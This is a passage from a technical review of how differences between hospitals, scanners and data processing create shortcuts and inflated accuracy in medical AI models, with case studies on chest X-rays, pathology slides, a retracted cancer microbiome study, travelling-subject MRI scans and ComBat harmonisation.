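Real networks also learn the shortcut described earlier in the example of hospitals A and B, where the share of sick patients differed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They recreated CheXNet, a neural network whose developers had reported that it detected pneumonia as well as radiologists on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained versions of it on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana University as an outside test.

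Pneumonia was labelled on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, as expected if the network was partly identifying the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then ranked the images only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, which gave an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so the formula for a two-site shortcut predicts an AUC of 0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2, or about 0.86. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images.

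To test whether the unequal shares caused the inflated result, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The third column below uses the two-site formula to show how well a model would do if it recognised only the hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on both hospitals | Network's AUC at Indiana |
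|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers changed only how pneumonia was distributed between the hospitals. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the plausible ranges for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The original two-hospital network reached 0.815 at Indiana, slightly above the networks trained on one hospital (0.725 and 0.756), so it had learned something useful besides the shortcut.

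Technicians place a metal token on the patient to show left and right, and its style revealed the hospital. Removing the token from the images would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital would not have avoided the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

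The hospitals differed in their patients and labelling as well as in equipment. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The gap in prevalence therefore included population shift and annotation shift, and Zech and colleagues could not say how much each contributed.

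### COVID-19 images from one source and other images from another

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Their training data often came close to the worst case, with all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used.

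DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a dataset that looked safer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, but the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. AUCs were above 0.99 on held-out images from the training sources and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset.

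The researchers tested some of the possible causes of this fall. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy, so the model's complexity was probably not the cause. The definition of a positive case could also have contributed, because X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

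Editing the images gave more direct evidence. The researchers swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative image, the network's predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, although the lungs had not changed. The positive image still scored about 99% with the other marker, so the network must have used other features too. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than 600-fold. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much smaller effects in almost every case.

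DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones. It altered the markers and the edges of the image, but it also made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The data therefore contained a disease signal alongside the shortcuts.

They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The edited images show that the networks used shortcuts, but it is harder to establish how much of the performance came from them. A network that looked only at the lungs might also lose accuracy on unfamiliar equipment, so shortcuts may not explain the whole fall in AUC. But some shortcuts may work in both datasets. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar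 way in both datasets. Even the AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks detected disease.

The study tested a common way of building models rather than the published models. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that developers tended to publish directions for building a model instead of the trained model. The team therefore built a representative network and hundreds of variants.

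Later work found similar problems in a dataset that others had used. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Those collections could still contain shortcuts that the classifiers were not designed to find.

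### Tissue slides that reveal the hospital

Differences between sources can be less obvious than a marker in the corner of an X-ray. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the appearance of the scanned image depends on the dye recipe, the staining time and the scanner. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection of tumour samples, contains slides from many hospitals. Researchers have trained models on these slides to predict mutations, survival and other features from the appearance of the tissue, and have often tested them on slides from the same hospitals.

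Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested whether a network could identify which hospital had submitted a slide. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers. A network given patients' clinical characteristics instead of slides averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explained little of the first network's performance. Standard methods for evening out the slides' colours lowered the first network's AUC, but it stayed above 0.85.

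Howard and colleagues also created a staining difference by altering the colours of 23 slides, picked at random from 69 from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and the most effective colour correction reduced its AUC only to 0.934. This resembled the results for real hospitals, which is why they think staining matters more than differences between the patients. However, they did not separately test image compression, which may also have helped to identify the hospital.

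Howard and colleagues tested whether networks that can recognise the hospital use it to predict features such as mutations. They compared pooled cross-validation with a stricter test, in which they divided the hospitals into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third. They chose the groups so that the feature being predicted was about equally common in each. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under pooled cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC in the stricter test and 20 could no longer be predicted. Across all 58 features they tried, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069.

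The size of the fall depended heavily on the feature. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer, the AUC dropped from 0.798 to 0.507. For a rearrangement of the ALK gene in one type of lung cancer, it dropped from 0.637 to 0.417. But predictions of HER2 status, which guides treatment in breast cancer, were no worse, and most of the mutations that the same group had earlier reported as predictable remained predictable with little or no loss.

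The errors in predicting ancestry also suggest that the networks were recognizing the hospital. The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with other Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to Chicago patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained without any Chicago slides. This comparison included only three patients of European ancestry, so it supports the main result but is not enough to establish it alone.

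A model can have a lower AUC at unfamiliar hospitals even if it did not rely on a shortcut. AUCs for rare mutations vary a lot by chance, and an AUC of 0.417 is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Howard and colleagues also point out that the stricter test can hide a real link between tissue and mutation if the link occurs at only one hospital.

A network trained to classify cancer can still produce features that reveal which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* compares two networks with the same structure on 8,579 TCGA slides. Features from the network trained on images of everyday objects identified the hospital with 70% accuracy. Features from the network trained to classify TCGA cancers identified it with more than 86% accuracy, though that network had the advantage of having already learned from TCGA slides.

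### A correction that created a signal

TCGA also contains DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, which led to a dispute about whether bacteria and viruses could be used to detect cancer. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* that most major cancers had their own microbial signature in tissue and blood. Most of their TCGA classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate. They also used microbial DNA in blood plasma to distinguish 69 healthy people from 100 cancer patients. The work helped to launch a diagnostics company.

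Some of the microbes were odd. The most important one for identifying a cancer of the adrenal gland was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-examined the raw data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two separate problems.

The first was that the original analysis had counted human DNA as bacterial. A sequencing machine outputs short pieces of DNA called reads, and software matches each read to known genomes. Poore's group had discarded reads that matched a human reference genome, but millions of human reads remained. Many draft bacterial genomes in public databases contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, and the group's database did not include the human genome as an alternative match. In 156 bladder samples, the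 original analysis had found an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, and the re-analysis found 36.

The second problem came from harmonisation, the step meant to remove differences between sequencing centres and other batches. None of the 79 adrenal tumours had any *Hepandensovirus* reads. After harmonisation, 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples from all the other groups had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore identify most of the adrenal tumours from a value that harmonisation had produced.

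To see how far this effect went, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 types of microbe for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the adjusted values and ran the original group's code. Across 32 cancers, the classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 did at least as well as the published ones. Since a classifier can't learn anything from raw counts that are all zero, the signal must have come from the adjustment, although they could not tell which step had gone wrong.

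Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended their original conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They said they had never given the adjustment software the cancer types. They also trained classifiers on raw and adjusted data within each sequencing centre, and found that the two sets of classifiers had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar microbes. A newer adjustment method led to the same result.

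This reply does not resolve the problem seen in the table of zeros. Software can add information about cancer type without being given it, if it adjusts each batch by a different amount and the batches contain different mixes of cancers. If the adjusted values encoded the sequencing centre, comparing samples within one centre would hide this added signal. Equal performance on the raw data does not prove that the signal was microbial, because the raw counts included human DNA misidentified as microbial.

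Sepich-Poore and colleagues also disputed the extent of that misidentification. They found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, and they still found cancer signatures after cleaning the data with newer tools. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain why even slight contamination matters. The human sequences that contaminate bacterial genomes often occur many times in human DNA, so huge numbers of human reads can match a single contaminated genome. In their larger re-analysis, from the same laboratory as the 2023 critique, half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high.

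*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, as reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert review confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin later withdrew a study of prognosis and drug response based on the same data, after an updated analysis failed to reproduce their results. The wider argument has continued, and in 2026 *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* notes that Poore's group refined its methods in a later study of fungi and considers the criticisms answered.

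### How much a re-analysis can prove

In all five cases, something other than the disease differed between the groups, and the held-out data contained the same difference. But some of the re-analyses provide stronger evidence than others.

If a network can be trained to identify the hospital from an image, a shortcut is available, but a diagnostic model may not use it. Howard and colleagues could identify the hospital from breast cancer slides almost perfectly, yet predictions of HER2 status from those slides remained accurate at hospitals outside the training data. To show that a model uses a shortcut, researchers need to change the shortcut without changing the disease, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers and Zech and colleagues did with the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital. Editing an image shows how one feature affects one prediction, but not how much of the model's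 overall accuracy depends on that feature.

High accuracy on data that cannot contain information about disease is more damaging to a published claim. The table of zeros is the clearest example, and the signal at m/z 2.79 is nearly as clear. Such results show that the reported accuracy could be reached without any disease signal, so it is no longer evidence of one.

Data behind a flawed finding can still contain a real disease signal. The retracted cancer study was wrong about many microbes, but Ge and colleagues found that some cancers do contain viral DNA that distinguishes them from healthy tissue. In the same data, 50 of 64 cervical tumours had more than 1,000 reads from some type of human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, while only one of 66 non-tumour samples had that many reads from the most common cancer-causing type.

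Where the acquisition difference entered determines whether researchers can still answer the medical question with the original data. The raw DNA sequences were still available, so researchers could replace the faulty processing and repeat the counts. Zech and colleagues had sick and healthy patients at each hospital, so they could measure accuracy within each one, although differences between departments remained. Researchers could not make this kind of comparison with the later ovarian data or with the COVID-19 collections that took positive and negative cases from separate sources. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases.

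## Experiments that image the same patient or tissue on several devices

When disease and equipment vary together in a dataset, re-analysis can often detect a difference in acquisition but can seldom measure its size. Paired rescans can measure it because they image the same patient or specimen with different devices or settings.

Results also differ by chance, even between two scans on one machine, because the patient lies a little differently and the signal is noisy. Suppose a model's scores for the same patient typically differ by 3 points between two scans on one scanner and by 5 points between scans on two scanners. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the change of scanner accounts for √(5² − 3²) = 4 points, provided both scanners are equally noisy. Without the repeat scans on one scanner, researchers would have attributed all 5 points to the change of scanner.

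The step that researchers repeat determines which parts of acquisition they can study.

| What researchers repeat | What stays fixed | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole scan, at several sites | The person, apart from changes between visits | Scanner, settings, positioning, staff |
| The digital scan of a glass slide | Tissue, cutting and staining | Optics, focus, colour processing |
| The reconstruction of one raw CT recording | Patient, position, radiation dose, hardware | Reconstruction software |

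Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, scanned 20 healthy volunteers on six MRI scanners each. Nine of them had five extra scans on one of those scanners, for 165 sessions in all. Almost every group of measurements varied more between scanners than between repeats on one scanner. For some groups of measurements, one person's results varied as much across scanners as different people's results did on a single scanner.

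Ordinary structural images were more stable than scans of water movement or brain activity. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) points out that water-movement and brain-activity scans usually rely on a very fast imaging technique that is sensitive to imperfections in the magnetic field. A person's brain remains recognisable on a different machine. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026), simple similarity measures could be used to tell whether two scans came from the same person, with an AUC above 0.986 for nine adults imaged on two makes of scanner.

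Volunteers and scanners can also change during a travelling study. Warrington and colleagues took more than two years to scan their first ten volunteers because of the pandemic, and two of the scanners received new software during the project. Some of the measured difference between scanners may therefore come from changes in the volunteers or the software.

### Nine men at twelve sites

Scans of healthy travellers can show how much scanners differ, but comparing that difference with the effect of a disease also requires scans of patients. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, combined travellers' scans with those of a large collection of patients. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, while people lay still. They divided the brain into 268 regions and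 calculated how closely the signals from each pair rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 connections per person.

The collection covered 805 people at nine Japanese sites: 482 healthy controls, 161 people with depression, 65 with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 49 with autism and 48 with schizophrenia. About a third of the connections differed significantly between sites. The sites differed in both their scanners and their participants. The healthy controls, for example, had an average age of 22.6 at one site and 45.4 at another.

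To separate the two, nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 travelled to all nine sites and three others, for a total of 411 sessions. The researchers then fitted one regression to both datasets, separately for each connection:

connection strength = overall average + measurement bias + sampling bias + disorder + person + noise

Measurement bias is the effect of a site's scanner and settings. Sampling bias is how a site's participants differ from similar participants elsewhere, with separate values for healthy people, people with depression and people with schizophrenia. The disorder term is the difference between patients and healthy people, and the person term is the difference between one traveller and the others. Travellers have no sampling or disorder terms. For everyone else, differences between individuals are part of the noise. Measurement bias is the same for everyone at a site, so the travellers'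 scans help to estimate it for the patients too.

Suppose a connection averages 0.30 in healthy people at hospital A and 0.24 in those at hospital B, and the travellers average 0.04 higher at A than at B. The scanners account for 0.04 of the 0.06 gap, and the remaining 0.02 comes from differences between the two groups of healthy people. The regression makes each kind of bias average zero across sites, so scanner A adds 0.02 and scanner B subtracts 0.02.

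Now suppose that hospital A also scans autistic patients, who average 0.35, and that hospital B scans none. Removing the scanner effect leaves 0.33, which is 0.06 above the overall healthy average of 0.27. Autism might add all 0.06, or it might add only 0.03, with the other 0.03 arising because hospital A sees unusual cases. The travellers' scans cannot distinguish these possibilities because the travellers are not autistic, but scans of autistic patients at hospital B could. If those patients averaged 0.28, removing hospital B's scanner effect would give 0.30, and the regression would estimate an autism effect of 0.045 and sampling biases of +0.015 at hospital A and −0.015 at hospital B.

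Yamashita and colleagues had this problem with their real data. All 49 autistic participants came from Showa University, so the estimated effect of autism includes anything unusual about that university's patients. Of the six sites in the regression, three had patients with depression and three had patients with schizophrenia. The regression used only the sites that had followed a common scanning protocol, which left at most 513 of the 805 people and excluded everyone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

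The next table gives the typical size of each effect, measured as its standard deviation across the 35,778 connections.

| Source of difference | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.0662 |
| Measurement bias | 0.0411 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.0377 |
| Depression | 0.0328 |
| Autism (including sampling bias) | 0.0297 |
| Sampling bias, healthy people | 0.0267 |
| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.0217 |
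| Sampling bias, depression | 0.0214 |

The scanner and its settings typically changed the measured strength of a connection about 25% more than depression did. The effects of scanners and disorders also overlapped somewhat, which makes them harder for a classifier to separate than if they affected different connections. The strongest correlation, 0.31, was between the effect of depression and the measurement bias at Showa University.

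The order of the middle rows is less certain than the large effect of the person. At most 48 people with schizophrenia contributed, and chance error in averages from small groups makes an effect look bigger. Even with the travellers, the equations did not fully determine every term, so the researchers penalised large values. Without this penalty, measurement bias and sampling bias showed a false correlation, even when the researchers shuffled the site labels. They chose the strength of the penalty to minimise such correlations, so the split between scanner and participants depends partly on that choice.

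The direction in which the image was encoded, a scanner setting, contributed more to measurement bias (0.0391) than the manufacturer (0.0318), the receiving coil (0.0239) or the scanner model (0.0152). A standard correction for the distortions this setting causes reduced measurement bias by only 3%.

Sampling bias also seems to arise partly because sites recruit from different populations. If every site drew from the same population, the bias would shrink towards zero as a site recruited more people. A model in which some bias remains at any sample size fitted the data from healthy controls better. The evidence is modest, with six sites and a p-value of 0.047 for better prediction, but it supports recruiting at many sites over recruiting more people at a few.

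### Using travellers to correct scans

Once the regression has estimated a site's measurement bias, researchers can subtract it from every scan made there without removing the differences between patients. Yamashita and colleagues estimated the bias on half of their data and subtracted it from the other half. This reduced measurement bias by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat, a common statistical adjustment that does not require scanning the same people at several sites.

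That comparison favours the traveller method because the same nine men contributed sessions to both halves, and the regression that produced the correction also measured its success. In tests on people from outside the collection, ComBat led to the best classifier for depression and the best predictions of age, but did worse than no correction for schizophrenia. The traveller method improved on uncorrected data in all three tasks.

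A later study, *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, found no difference between traveller-based correction and ComBat on brain structure. Fourteen travellers visited four scanners, and measurements of the same people differed significantly between scanners in 40 of 82 brain regions. The researchers used a reliability score that approaches 1 when differences between people far exceed differences between their repeat scans. It averaged 0.597 on the raw data, 0.681 after traveller-based correction and 0.683 after ComBat. Travellers may be more useful for functional scans, or where sites recruit very different people, but these two studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

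Travellers can also test a correction developed on another dataset. Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, evaluated a neural network that redraws a brain scan as if it came from a chosen scanner. One of their tests used a man who had been scanned on 116 machines. The standard deviation of his measured cerebral white matter volume across machines fell from 6.2% of the mean before the correction to 1.5% after it. However, a network that turned every scan into the same average brain would do even better on this test, because scans of one man cannot show whether the network erases differences between people. A fuller test needs several travellers, to check that the correction preserves the differences between them.

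### Glass slides on several scanners

Tissue slides are easier to rescan than people. To build the *SCORPION* dataset, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 stained slides on five scanners and cropped the same ten regions from each slide's scans, which gave 480 tissue regions with five images of each.

The researchers first plotted the colours and image features of all 2,400 images without matching images of the same tissue. The five scanners overlapped so much that they looked nearly interchangeable. The researchers then plotted how far each image differed from one reference scanner's image of the same tissue. The scanners now separated clearly in image features, and all but one also separated clearly in colour. The large variation in tissue from place to place had hidden a consistent scanner effect. A hospital that compares only the overall distributions of images from its old and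 new scanners could miss such an effect for the same reason.

Ryu and colleagues also tested whether the scanner changed a model's output. They trained a network on slides from two of the five scanners to outline cancer and the surrounding tissue, then compared its outlines on matching images from different scanners. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is 100 when two outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. The score averaged 84.9 across pairs of scanners and was 75.6 for the worst pair. Training with artificially altered colours, plus a penalty when the outlines for an image and its altered copy disagreed, raised these figures to as much as 90.3 and 85.4.

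A model that gives the same answer for every slide has perfect agreement between scanners, so high agreement does not establish accuracy. In the version above, accuracy on a separate set of labelled slides also rose slightly, from 80.0 to 82.1. When the penalty was too strong, agreement kept improving but accuracy fell.

Changing the scanner made less difference in a study of prostate biopsies. For *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 slides from 185 patients in the Kurdistan region of Iraq on two large scanners and a cheap compact one. Three models trained to grade cancer on 51,247 Scandinavian slides then graded every scan. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

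Average agreement between scanners for the three models was 0.956, 0.929 and 0.905 on the five-step ISUP grade, and 0.941, 0.899 and 0.872 on the more detailed Gleason score. Most slides received the same ISUP grade on every scanner, and most of the others moved by one step. Changing the scanner affected the ISUP grade less than changing the pathologist, since pathologists who read a subset of the slides agreed with one another at 0.799.

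These figures may somewhat overstate grading performance, because 164 of the slides were benign and the models were better at recognising cancer than at grading it. They don't contradict SCORPION, because an outline can shift at its edges without changing the grade of the whole slide, and the prostate models had far more training data. A hospital would need to run its own model on paired slides to know which result to expect.

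*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses the SCORPION pairs to build a correction that needs only one scan of a new slide. It corrects the output of foundation models, general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. The method first learns from the paired scans how these numbers shift between a reference scanner and the others. To correct a region on a new slide, it compares the slide's nine other regions with similar tissue from the reference scanner, estimates the shift from the differences and subtracts it from the region's numbers.

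The correction brought the numbers for matching regions 16.3% to 38.5% closer together, depending on the foundation model and on whether the scanner had appeared in training. To find out how much the slide itself contributed, Hou and Huang replaced the nine other regions with regions from a different slide imaged on the same scanner. Only 6.3% to 8.9% of the benefit depended on using the right slide, so the correction relies mainly on information about the scanner. For one of the two foundation models, a simpler correction that ignored the other regions brought the numbers even closer together.

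Hou and Huang did not test whether any diagnosis improved. They had planned to use benign tissue on the prostate slides to correct the images of tumours, but this required ten patients with enough suitable tissue for training, and at most six had it. Both collections contain repeat scans of finished slides, so neither can show the effect of cutting or staining the tissue in another laboratory.

### One CT scan reconstructed twice

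A CT scanner records raw X-ray measurements, and software uses a filter called a reconstruction kernel to turn them into an image. A sharp kernel shows finer edges than a soft one, but also more noise. Both kernels can be applied to the same recording, so the two images can't differ in the patient's position or the radiation dose.

Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran a nodule detector on such pairs from a lung-cancer screening trial. Nodules are small spots in the lung, and guidelines use cut-offs of 6 and 8 millimetres to decide on follow-up. Across 155 nodules, changing the kernel changed the measured diameter by an average of 0.27 millimetres and moved eight nodules (5.2%) into a different size category. The detector's confidence did not change significantly.

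In a larger set of 367 nodules, Soliman counted a change of category only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 millimetres, the noise level in repeat measurements. Changing only the kernel moved 12% of nodules measuring 6 to 10 millimetres into another category (plausible range 6% to 19%), and none of those above 10 millimetres. For patients near a cut-off, follow-up advice could therefore depend on a software setting. A hospital that monitored only the detector's confidence would have missed these category changes.

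The stable confidence is limited evidence about detection because the comparison included only the 155 nodules that the detector found in both images. It excluded any nodule that the detector found with one kernel but missed with the other. Soliman also tested only one detector.

The same paper reports that noise has the opposite effect, lowering the detector's confidence, especially for nodules under 6 millimetres, without changing their measured size. This result comes from artificially degraded scans, not paired ones. The paper's simulated change of kernel altered diameters by about 1 millimetre, roughly four times as much as the real change, but altered the fine texture of the image only about an eighth as much. The simulated noise may be similarly unrealistic, so the size of the effect of noise on real low-dose scans remains uncertain.

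Image headers may not record differences in how images were reconstructed. In scans of a test object, images from two reconstruction methods had the same kernel label, "STANDARD", but a simple analysis of the pixels could tell them apart with an AUC of up to 0.99.

### What a small group of travellers leaves out

The nine men in the Japanese study were young and healthy, as were most of the 20 volunteers in the British one. Scanning the same people more times averages out the noise of individual scans, but it cannot show how a scanner affects older people or larger bodies. If the scanner effect varies from person to person, the uncertainty about its average falls only with the square root of the number of people scanned. Halving the uncertainty from this variation in the Japanese study would have required 36 men instead of nine, each visiting 12 sites.

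Cost usually prevents researchers from imaging the same patient on several devices, and Hays and colleagues describe data from people scanned at more than one site as "almost never available". With X-rays and CT, the extra radiation is another obstacle. Imaging each woman on more than one device in the Swiss mammography comparison would have required a second set of X-rays. Reconstructing two images from the raw data of one scan avoids the extra dose, but it cannot compare two machines.

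Rescans also cover only the devices and software that existed when researchers made them, so a correction may work less well on a new device. When Hou and Huang left a scanner out of training, the improvement on that scanner fell from 38.5% to 25.6% for one foundation model and from 21.1% to 16.3% for the other. Some effects may carry over better. Soliman found that switching from a soft to a sharp kernel shifted the detector's internal features, though not necessarily the measured diameters, in nearly the same direction for four manufacturers.

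The hardest limit to overcome is that a device may affect diseased and healthy tissue differently. Suppose a new scanner lowers a model's score by 4 points in healthy people and by 10 points in patients with small tumours. A correction from healthy travellers would add back 4 points and leave the patients' scores 6 points too low. The regression of Yamashita and colleagues has no term for this difference, because it models a scanner as adding the same amount to everyone. In Soliman's simulations, noise reduced confidence most for the smallest nodules, which suggests that a scanner's effect is not always uniform. Scans of volunteers without nodules could not have revealed this pattern.

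Measuring this interaction requires imaging both sick and healthy people on the same devices. Hays and colleagues scanned nine travellers with stable multiple sclerosis and five healthy ones on a three-month schedule, but reported results only for the whole group. The Iraqi slides allow a larger comparison, since 175 malignant and 164 benign slides were scanned on the same three scanners. However, the published agreement between scanners combines the two groups, so it does not show whether the choice of scanner matters more for cancerous tissue.

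## Experiments that remove site information from data and models

Few projects can scan the same people or slides on more than one scanner, so most researchers who combine data from several hospitals have to estimate the differences between sites from ordinary patients. They then either harmonise the data before training a model or train the model not to use site information. Either approach can remove signs of disease along with the effects of the scanner.

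### How ComBat adjusts a measurement

ComBat began as a method for gene-activity data and is now common in brain imaging. It treats each feature separately, such as the thickness of one brain region, and assumes that a site can shift the feature's values and stretch or squeeze them. Fitzgerald and Talavage (2025), in *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*, set out the model, which in words is

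measurement = overall average + covariate effects + site shift + site scale × noise

Covariates are recorded traits, such as age and sex, whose effects the analyst wants to keep. The adjustment has five steps:

1. For each feature, a regression estimates the overall average, the covariate effects and the spread of the noise.
2. ComBat subtracts the average and the covariate effects from each measurement and divides by the spread, which gives a standardised value.
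3. At each site, the mean of the standardised values estimates the shift and their standard deviation estimates the scale.
4. ComBat shrinks both estimates towards what is typical of the other features at that site.
5. It then calculates the harmonised value:

harmonised value = spread × (standardised value − shift) / scale + overall average + covariate effects

Suppose a feature has an average of 50 and a spread of 10, and one site has a shift of 0.5 and a scale of 1.25. A measurement of 67.5 at that site has a standardised value of 1.75. Subtracting the shift leaves 1.25, and dividing by the scale gives 1, which converts back to a harmonised value of 60.

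The shrinkage in step 4 reduces the effect of chance on the estimated shifts at small sites. If most features at a site have a shift near 0.5 but one appears to have a shift of 1.5, the larger value may be due to chance. Assuming true shifts vary between features by about 0.3, ComBat would use a shift of about 1.0 for that feature if the site had ten patients and 1.4 if it had 90.

### Losing the disease signal

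ComBat attributes any difference between sites to acquisition unless a covariate explains it. Suppose hospitals A and B have identical scanners and 100 patients each, and 80 patients at A and 20 at B have a disease that raises lung brightness from 50 to 60. The average is 58 at A and 52 at B. Shifting both averages to the overall average of 55 lowers every value at A by 3 and raises every value at B by 3. Across both hospitals, sick patients now average 58.2 and healthy ones 51.8, so the difference has shrunk from 10 units to 6.4. The adjustment has also created a site effect, because healthy patients now average 47 at A and 53 at B.

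Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured this loss on real data. They sampled patients so that the outcome was either much more common at some sites than at others or equally common at all of them. In the unequal version of the dementia task, one site had 100 patients with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 healthy people, and the other had the reverse. The table gives the AUCs. In the last column, ComBat received the true outcome as a covariate, even for the test patients.

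| Task | Outcome across sites | Raw data | ComBat | ComBat given the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from brain scans | Unequal | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Sex, from brain scans | Equal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or mild impairment, from brain scans | Unequal | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or mild impairment, from brain scans | Equal | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis, from blood tests | Unequal | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
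| Death from sepsis, from blood tests | Equal | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Part of the fall from 0.81 to 0.64 may be desirable, because a model trained on the raw data could use the site as a shortcut. But 0.64 is below the 0.71 that models reached when the site carried no information, which suggests that ComBat also removed real signs of dementia. This comparison is rough because the two versions used different patients. The effect was clearer when the researchers predicted age from four datasets with separate age ranges. After ComBat, the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone, and its typical error rose from 6 years to 16.

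When the outcome was equally common at every site, ComBat did no harm, but pooling the raw data worked about as well in every task. Nieto and colleagues acknowledge that harmonisation might help with other data, and real collections usually fall between their two extremes.

### Keeping the diagnosis can create false confidence

Analysts can protect the disease signal by including the diagnosis as a covariate. ComBat then estimates the site shift by, in effect, comparing sick patients with sick patients and healthy people with healthy people. In the example of the two identical scanners, it would find no shift and keep all 10 units.

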